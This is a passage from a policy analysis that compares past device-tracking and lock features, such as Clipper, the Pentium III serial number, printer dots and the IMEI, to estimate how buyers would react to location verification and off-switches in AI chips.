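Perhaps a feature's acceptance depends on whether the owner gets anything from it. This explanation fits Activation Lock, the Xeon number and BitLocker's spare keys. It does not fit the printer dots, which do nothing for the printer's owner, or Clipper, which offered buyers a stronger cipher than the usual one.

Features may also survive because somebody uses them. Every surviving feature had a committed user, though this was often a phone network, a police force or HP itself rather than the device's owner. Clipper and the Pentium III number had few users, Intel probably sold few unlock codes, and Nvidia's limit no longer served a purpose after Ethereum stopped rewarding mining. Sanchar Saathi is the exception, because millions of people had downloaded the voluntary version and the government had a use for the compulsory one. Low use can also result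 from protest rather than being a separate cause, as was probably partly true of the Pentium III number.

A closely related explanation is how much the company or government would lose by removing the feature. HP would lose ink sales if it removed its lock, and Deere's dealers would lose repair work. But dropping Clipper would save the government the cost of running the escrow system, and the Indian ministry gave up an order that was only five days old. It is hard to find a case that contradicts this explanation, but that calls for caution because, except in a few cases such as HP's, the main evidence of what would be lost is often the decision to keep or withdraw the feature.

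A rule that binds every maker might also help protect a feature, because no competitor can win customers by leaving it out, but such a rule is neither sufficient nor necessary. The IMEI had one from the start, and California later required something like Activation Lock. Both features survived. The order to install Sanchar Saathi would also have applied to every phone maker, but it lasted less than a week. HP and Deere have kept their restrictions without such a rule.

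Organised opposition can clearly help get a feature withdrawn. Campaigners collected most of the public comments against Clipper and turned Intel's product launch into a privacy dispute. But they also organised against the printer dots, with no apparent effect on the makers, and Keurig changed its policy without facing a boycott. Groups may also prefer campaigns they think they can win, which would make organisation look more effective than it is.

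### What research on defaults can explain

A 2003 article by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein made organ donation the best-known example of how defaults influence choices. In some countries adults are donors unless they opt out, and in others only if they sign up. Johnson and Goldstein found that registration rates were on average about six times as high in the opt-out countries.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) later combined 58 sets of results from such comparisons, covering 73,675 people. Where the choice was yes or no, making "yes" the default raised the share of people who ended up with "yes" by 27 percentage points on average. At that average, if 40 per cent of owners would turn on a feature themselves, about 67 per cent would have it on if it were on by default. But the effect varied greatly. It was clearly positive in 46 sets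 of results, unclear in ten and clearly negative in two.

Jachimowicz and colleagues give three reasons why defaults work. People may take the default as a recommendation, they may see switching as giving up something they already have, and keeping the default takes no effort. All three plausibly apply to BitLocker, since leaving the recovery key with Microsoft looks recommended and moving it takes some work.

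The size of the effect is uncertain. Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove any options. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The average effect across all nudges fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was too weak to establish whether there was any effect.

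Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, shared these doubts but made an exception for defaults. They cited the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, large effects were underreported, though they advised caution about the check. A 2023 analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, put the average effect of defaults at 0.58, with a likely range of 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably influence choices, but a new one won't necessarily shift them by 27 points.

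There is less research on privacy. The 2021 review *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* covered 78 papers, only four of which were mainly about defaults. Their results mostly fit the wider pattern. For example, people on a social network shared less when its default settings were restrictive.

Research on defaults doesn't explain why the boycott of the Pentium III continued after Intel promised to keep the chip's serial number off by default. That research measures what individuals choose when offered a choice. Turning a feature off by default can greatly reduce how many people use it without changing any opponent's mind. Intel's opponents objected to the company's power to offer the choice, and to what websites might later demand.

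The organ donation research also shows why a high rate under an opt-out rule is poor evidence of approval. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.21 per million people a year, which could be due to chance, while living donors fell by 4.59 per million. The paper's surveys and experiments found that people were less willing to donate while alive because they thought the opt-out rule had already solved the shortage.

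Relatives can also still refuse. According to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (2026), Dutch families whom staff approached agreed to donation in 56 per cent of cases in 2025, down from 60 per cent in 2021. Under the old opt-in system, no more than 48 per cent had agreed. Someone who has never changed a setting may likewise object when a company or the police first use it.

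### Contextual integrity and the movement of information

The theory of contextual integrity can explain why people accept the same kind of number in one place and reject it in another. Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) sets out the theory, which holds that privacy means information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting, such as a doctor's surgery or a shop, not that it stays secret.

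Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement of information by five features, or parameters. Here they are applied to three of the identifiers:

| Parameter | IMEI on a phone network | Pentium III number on a shop's website | Printer dots in an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The subscriber | The customer | Whoever owned or used the printer |
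| Who sends it | The phone | A program on the customer's computer | Whoever hands over the page |
| Who receives it | The network operator | The shop | The police, with the maker's help |
| Type of information | The handset's number | The processor's number | The printer's number, often with the time |
| Terms on which it moves | The network checks it before connecting the phone | The shop asks and the customer agrees | The owner gets no notice and gives no consent |

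The theory fits the first two identifiers well. A mobile operator already knows who its subscribers are, so receiving the IMEI changes little. A shop does not normally receive a permanent number for each person who browses, so the Pentium III number broke an existing norm. Nissenbaum also rejects notice and consent as sufficient protection for privacy, which helps explain why the opt-in default did not satisfy Intel's critics. The default let users decide whether to share the number but did not change who could receive it.

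The theory fits the printer dots much less well. A person who posts an anonymous letter does not expect it to contain the printer's serial number, so the theory implies that people should object, but few did. Nissenbaum offers a possible reason when she warns that raw data with no obvious meaning, such as bare map coordinates, can escape privacy norms. A printer's serial number, though not her subject, also means little until someone matches it to a sales record. The theory also does not explain the reaction to HP's lock, where the main complaint was that the printer stopped working with other firms' ink.

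The verdicts of contextual integrity depend heavily on the comparison someone chooses. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, explains that judging whether a new practice breaks a norm requires comparing it with a familiar one. Even if it does break a norm, it may be justified because it serves the purposes of the setting. Intel could have compared its processor serial number to the identity check at a bank, and its critics could have compared it to a shopkeeper noting down everyone who walks in. Diamantis fears that companies would usually win such arguments in court because they have more money and experience. When the theory is used to explain past cases, there is also a danger that someone who knows the outcome will pick the comparison that predicts it.

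### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, described two ways customers respond when a product gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. If leaving is difficult, more of them should complain.

Some evidence from other industries supports this. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) studied tweets to large American airlines and found that complaints about poor service rose more where the airline dominated the market. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) shows that in theory more competition could raise or lower the number of complaints, but its data on local telephone companies largely support Hirschman.

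This describes Keurig, HP and Deere well. Many coffee drinkers avoided Keurig's new machine, while HP's and Deere's customers could not easily leave and complained or sued instead.

Hirschman's idea does not explain the printer dots. An office that needed colour laser printing could not easily avoid them, so it should have complained, but complaints were rare. Exit and voice both depend on customers noticing that a product has become worse, and the dots do not make a printer work worse. Clipper fits the idea poorly for a different reason. People could easily avoid buying it, yet they protested loudly. They feared that unescrowed phones would disappear from the market, which may explain why they complained while they could still buy something else.

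### Protest and withdrawal

Backlash and outcome are related, but not closely:

| | Strong or moderate backlash | Weak or no backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or altered | Clipper, Pentium III number, Sanchar Saathi order, Keurig | Intel's paid unlock, Nvidia's mining limit |
| Kept | HP, Deere | Xeon number, IMEI, printer dots, Activation Lock, BitLocker keys |

Four of the six features that met substantial backlash changed, compared with two of the other seven. This is consistent with protest having some influence, but substantial backlash was neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to change.

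The best predictor of protest is outside control combined with a loss or threat that ordinary owners could recognise. A third party had sole control of five of the six features in the left-hand column, and websites could read the sixth. Owners did not need technical knowledge to object to someone listening to their calls, or to a printer that rejected a full cartridge. The IMEI and the printer dots were also under outside control, but most owners could use their phones and printers for years without noticing any effect. Nvidia's limit cost miners money, but they were a small group and many gamers welcomed the limit.

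Withdrawal depended more on how much the decision-maker stood to lose from it. Few customers wanted Clipper, few software firms wanted the Pentium III number, and Nvidia no longer needed its limit. HP and Deere had valuable businesses to protect, and years of complaints and lawsuits have led to settlements but have not completely removed either restriction. Keurig was in between, because its pod business was worth protecting but the lock seemed to be hurting sales of the machines that use the pods, so the company gave up part of the lock.

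Alternatives matter at this stage because they can raise the cost of keeping an unpopular feature. Secrecy mainly affects whether and when protest starts. Control, choice and purpose seem to affect how people react more than they affect what the maker does next. Combining the explanations this way fits the thirteen cases better than any single explanation, but the combination is also more flexible, so the cases were less likely to contradict it.

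### How much depends on a single entry

Some of the patterns are fragile. Changing one doubtful entry at a time gives these results:

| Entry changed | Pattern with the original entry | Pattern after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium III number: choice from "opt-in" to "none" | 3 of the 4 features that owners could refuse were kept and used | 3 of 3 |
| Clipper: choice from "none" to "opt-in" | 3 of the 4 features that owners could refuse were kept and used | 3 of 5 |
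| Keurig: outcome from "kept but altered" to "kept though contested" | 3 of the 4 features with ready alternatives were withdrawn or altered | 2 of 4 |

The Pentium III number is the only withdrawn feature that counts as optional, but two other classifications are defensible. If a feature with an unreliable off switch isn't optional, then every optional feature succeeded. If Clipper was optional, as the government said, then optional features failed almost as often as they succeeded.

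The Keurig entry matters even more to the argument about alternatives. If the sealed pods it continued to block are the relevant test, Keurig kept its lock, as HP did. The two cases would then have the same outcome, and the idea that choice before purchase puts pressure on makers would lose its clearest support.

None of these changes alters the finding that protest and withdrawal often come apart.

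## What the comparison implies for AI chips

The earlier cases suggest asking two separate questions about any new feature in AI chips, whether buyers would protest and whether the company or government behind it would then give way. Protest tended to follow a threat that ordinary owners could recognise, while withdrawal depended more on what the decision-maker would lose. Thirteen cases can support only informed guesses about the answers for AI chips.

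### Four designs and their closest precedents

| Design | Closest past case | What they share | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier read only at inspection | Intel's Xeon number | Only someone with access to the server can read it | The Xeon number helps owners find faulty chips, while an inspector looks for missing ones |
| Location software the customer may install | Activation Lock | The owner decides whether to use it | People lose phones, but a data centre usually knows where its chips are |
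| Location checks as a condition of sale | IMEI | Buyers cannot refuse it, and someone else runs the check | A network uses the IMEI to provide a service, but a chip works equally well without location checks |
| Licence or off-switch held by a maker or government | HP's cartridge lock | An outsider can stop a working product after the sale | A blocked printer is a nuisance, but blocked chips could close a cloud company |

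Inspections should meet the least opposition, because the chips already contain identifying numbers and would not have to do anything new, but they are expensive. *Tracking AI Chips*, the September 2026 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared several ways to check where chips are. Only physical inspections and checks based on signal delay met all four of its criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

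CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that inspections did not find more chips per dollar than signal checks in any scenario. The result held for all the values CSET tried, but it could still depend on assumptions that all the scenarios shared. It also does not account for how buyers would react. CSET recommends using both methods, with inspectors following up the leads that signal checks produce.

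CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the cost of the server network at up to $12.5 million a year. If 100,000 chips shared that cost, it would come to at most $125 per chip a year. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the price of location checks is unlikely to be buyers' main objection.

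Optional location software should also meet little resistance. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the location checks that Congress is considering to Apple's Find My. The comparison better fits the software Nvidia first planned, which TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described as an optional update for customers to install. But smugglers could also decline to install it. If officials treated refusal as suspicious, the software would be optional in name only, as critics feared the Pentium III serial number would become.

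Whether buyers would accept compulsory location checks is harder to judge. They could come to see the checks as routine, as they did the IMEI. But India dropped its order to install Sanchar Saathi within five days of issuing it, which suggests they might not. However, phone makers resisted that order, whereas Nvidia itself is imposing its Fleet Intelligence tracking software on foreign neoclouds.

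Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when these customers must comply, which generations of chips the rule covers or what happens to customers who refuse. If the rule applies only to new purchases, buyers can take it into account before they pay. If Nvidia extends it to chips they already own, they will have the same complaint as HP's printer customers, that the rules changed after they bought the product.

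A licence or off-switch would probably meet the strongest opposition, because the threat is easy to understand and the owner cannot remove it. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether other countries could "stomach the risks". Some phone buyers accept a lock that a lender can trigger, but they get the phone before they have paid for it. A cloud company that has paid in full for its chips has less reason to let someone else switch them off.

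### How AI chips differ from phones and printers

Companies buy AI chips in large numbers and employ engineers who understand them, which should reduce opposition based on mistakes, such as the belief that the Pentium III broadcast its serial number. But the printer dots survived because few people noticed them, and a tracking system in AI chips is unlikely to escape such informed buyers. Large customers can also do more than individual owners to change a feature, as the big computer makers did when they switched off the Pentium III number.

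The chips' location in data centres should mostly reduce opposition. A server's location does not reveal a person's movements, and the exporter already knows the delivery address, so confirming it later reveals little. Data about what the chips are doing is more sensitive, because a cloud company would not want its competitors to know how many of its chips are idle. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 Nvidia chips, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that nearly 60 per cent were idle when Lava looked.

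Another problem is that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, according to CSIS. A chip that doesn't respond to a check may therefore be in storage rather than in China, and its honest owner would have to explain the missing response.

Governments are among the customers, which should increase opposition. They have secrets to protect and may not want their computing to depend on another country's permission. Unlike printer owners, they can also close a market. The newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that China told its customs agents in January 2026 to block Nvidia's H200 chip, just after Washington had cleared it for sale.

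Tracking AI chips is meant to restrain some buyers, and honest buyers gain little from it unless it makes approval easier. That should also raise opposition, because most of the features that lasted without dispute gave owners something useful. The printer dots are an exception. They were meant to catch counterfeiters, whom few people wanted to defend, and honest cloud companies may feel the same way about smugglers. But Chinese technology firms, unlike counterfeiters, have a government to speak for them.

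### What buyers could use instead

The main alternatives to Nvidia's chips are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including these. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. All three companies are American, so a foreign buyer who switched from Nvidia to one of the others would still depend on American export rules.

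**American cloud companies** have the best alternatives but the least need for them. Google and Amazon can use their own chips, although switching quickly would be difficult. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the largest American cloud companies already have too few chips and face growing backlogs for Nvidia's newest ones. The Chip Security Act would affect these companies mainly through chips they send to data centres abroad, and Nvidia's tracking rule does not apply to them.

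American data centres might gain business. In November 2026 the Commerce Department limited how much computing power data centres abroad can rent to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* warns that a rule that applies only abroad could move these rentals from Malaysia to the suburbs of Washington.

**Cloud providers in allied countries** face tracking and have no chip of their own to use instead. CSIS argues that controls built into American chips could help rivals in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, which buyers may see as more neutral. Epoch's figures suggest that these rivals could not replace Nvidia soon. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million and says that major design changes usually take two to three years. Distrust might therefore not reduce sales until years after a tracking rule takes effect, so steady sales at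 first would be weak evidence that buyers had accepted it.

**Gulf and South-East Asian buyers** depend on the United States for both AI chips and permission to buy them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the four Asian countries covered by the November licence rule had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, and called the region a smuggling hub. The rule names no Gulf state, but CSIS lists the United Arab Emirates alongside Malaysia as a centre for diverting chips. Honest companies in these places may accept tracking because it lets them answer suspicions of smuggling.

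The Chinese company Huawei is the obvious non-American supplier. It aimed to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips by the end of 2026 and expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up 60 per cent from 2025, according to Jordamøn. But the Chinese government is steering its companies towards domestic chips, so Huawei may have few to spare for customers in Malaysia or the Gulf. Buyers would also have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's software.

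Chinese firms have the strongest reason to avoid American tracking and the most support for doing so. Jordamøn reports that Shanghai and other cities have begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. But many firms still want Nvidia chips. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites researchers who attribute this preference to better performance, greater availability and more mature software. It also reports that Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips by 2025.

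More recent evidence also suggests that Chinese AI companies depend on Nvidia. Before training, a program fills an AI model with pseudorandom numbers in a pattern that depends on the type of chip used, and traces of this pattern can survive training. The researcher Will Depue found that the traces in six models from four Chinese companies matched the pattern from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. His method also correctly identified the chip type for all 24 models whose makers had disclosed their hardware. It cannot show where the chips were, so the companies may have rented them abroad.

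One of the six was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Jordamøn says Huawei's new chip runs DeepSeek V4 for users. DeepSeek therefore seems to have replaced Nvidia for some but not all of its work.

Beijing's policy has exceptions too. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that China officially exempted ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent from its restrictions on American chips in 2026, and that officials often ignore smuggled chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October.

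Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, though it warns that the true figure could be very different. It estimates that they rent two-fifths of this, or about 1.1 million, abroad. Location checks do not affect renters, who therefore have little reason to object.

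### Buyers' views and sellers' claims about them

The clearest objection on the buyers' side has come from the Chinese government, which summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai later listed monitoring throughout a chip's life among the conditions the United States might attach to sales. Neither the summons nor the analysis shows what Chinese companies would choose for themselves, and the demand for smuggled and rented chips suggests that many would accept some risk.

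Richard Rudometkin, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, was more favourable and told Martin he was willing to adopt the tracking software. But he wants the sales to go ahead, and his customers would be the ones subject to the software.

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that hasty tracking rules could damage global trust in American chips. This is plausible, but the association represents companies that would have to build the tracking mechanisms. Nvidia has decided to impose tracking on some of its customers, which suggests that it does not expect many of them to leave.

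According to CSIS, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried about American control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also mattered, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed. The example is more relevant to an off-switch in AI chips than to location tracking, because the worry was about control.

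CSIS also says that American technology companies lost business because of the Clipper chip, and that the chip led European and Asian firms to market alternatives. It is doubtful that Clipper itself did much damage, because only AT&T released a full product based on the chip's escrow system. Export controls on ordinary encryption are a more likely reason for lost sales abroad.

### Terms that might make tracking more acceptable

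Published code would answer one of the main complaints about Clipper, which was that its cipher was secret. Nvidia has published the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' servers, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the program can only read data there. But the program sends that data to Nvidia's cloud service, and customers can't tell from the published code what happens to it afterwards. The Pentium III serial number is also a reason to doubt how much openness helps, since its critics knew how it worked and opposed it anyway.

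An outside body could run the checks or test them. CSET recommends that a certified independent organisation operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, while CSIS wants government standards experts to review the technology before anyone requires it. A German magazine found a flaw in the Pentium III's off switch, which is a reason for early independent testing. But Clipper stayed unpopular even after outside experts approved its cipher. The government had chosen those experts, and foreign buyers may be equally wary of an auditor certified by the US government.

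The law could forbid wider uses of tracking. California's phone law let owners refuse the anti-theft lock, which has since become routine. The Center for AI Safety says the Chip Security Act would explicitly forbid backdoors like Clipper's. But governments later used the IMEI to collect import duty, which shows how an identifier's uses can widen. Foreign buyers have no vote in American elections, and Congress could change the law after the chips are installed. Foster's plan for compulsory operating licences will give buyers a reason to take that possibility seriously.

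Disclosing only a rough location would fit the stated purpose. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the bill, said that chips should be tagged "so we can tell what country" they go to. Signal checks cannot provide much more than a rough location anyway, since even CSET's best figure of about 20 miles is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Limiting who can read an identifier need not make it useless. When Android 10 stopped ordinary apps from reading the IMEI, for example, networks kept their access to it.

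Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even less revealing check, in which systems installed together regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. This shows that the systems are still together but not where they are, so a smuggler who moved the whole group would probably pass. Police could match the printer dots to sales records, which is a reason not to expect too much privacy from limited data.

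Buyers might accept more controls on AI chips if they got something in return. CSIS suggests voluntary checks that would give trusted companies easier access to American technology. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a similar arrangement that already existed, an export authorisation under which applicants had to be able to show that their chips had stayed in the intended country. Activation Lock supports this approach because it offers phone owners a clear benefit. Intel also promised benefits from its serial number, but hardly any software firms used it.

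American policy has changed too often to make such a bargain reliable. The authorisation belonged to a set of Biden-era rules that the Trump administration told officials not to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* reports that the administration then withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026. A company that installed tracking in exchange for faster approvals could lose those approvals a year later and still be left with the tracking.

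Shared control matters most for a licence or off-switch. Activation Lock shows that people will accept a lock that relies on a company's server if they can choose whether to turn it on. Clipper also divided control, but both escrow agents holding its keys belonged to the American government, so this did little to reassure people who distrusted that government. Foreign buyers would probably want their own government, or another they trust, to have a say before anyone could shut down their chips. But a buyer's government with enough power to prevent a wrongful shutdown could also keep smuggled chips running.
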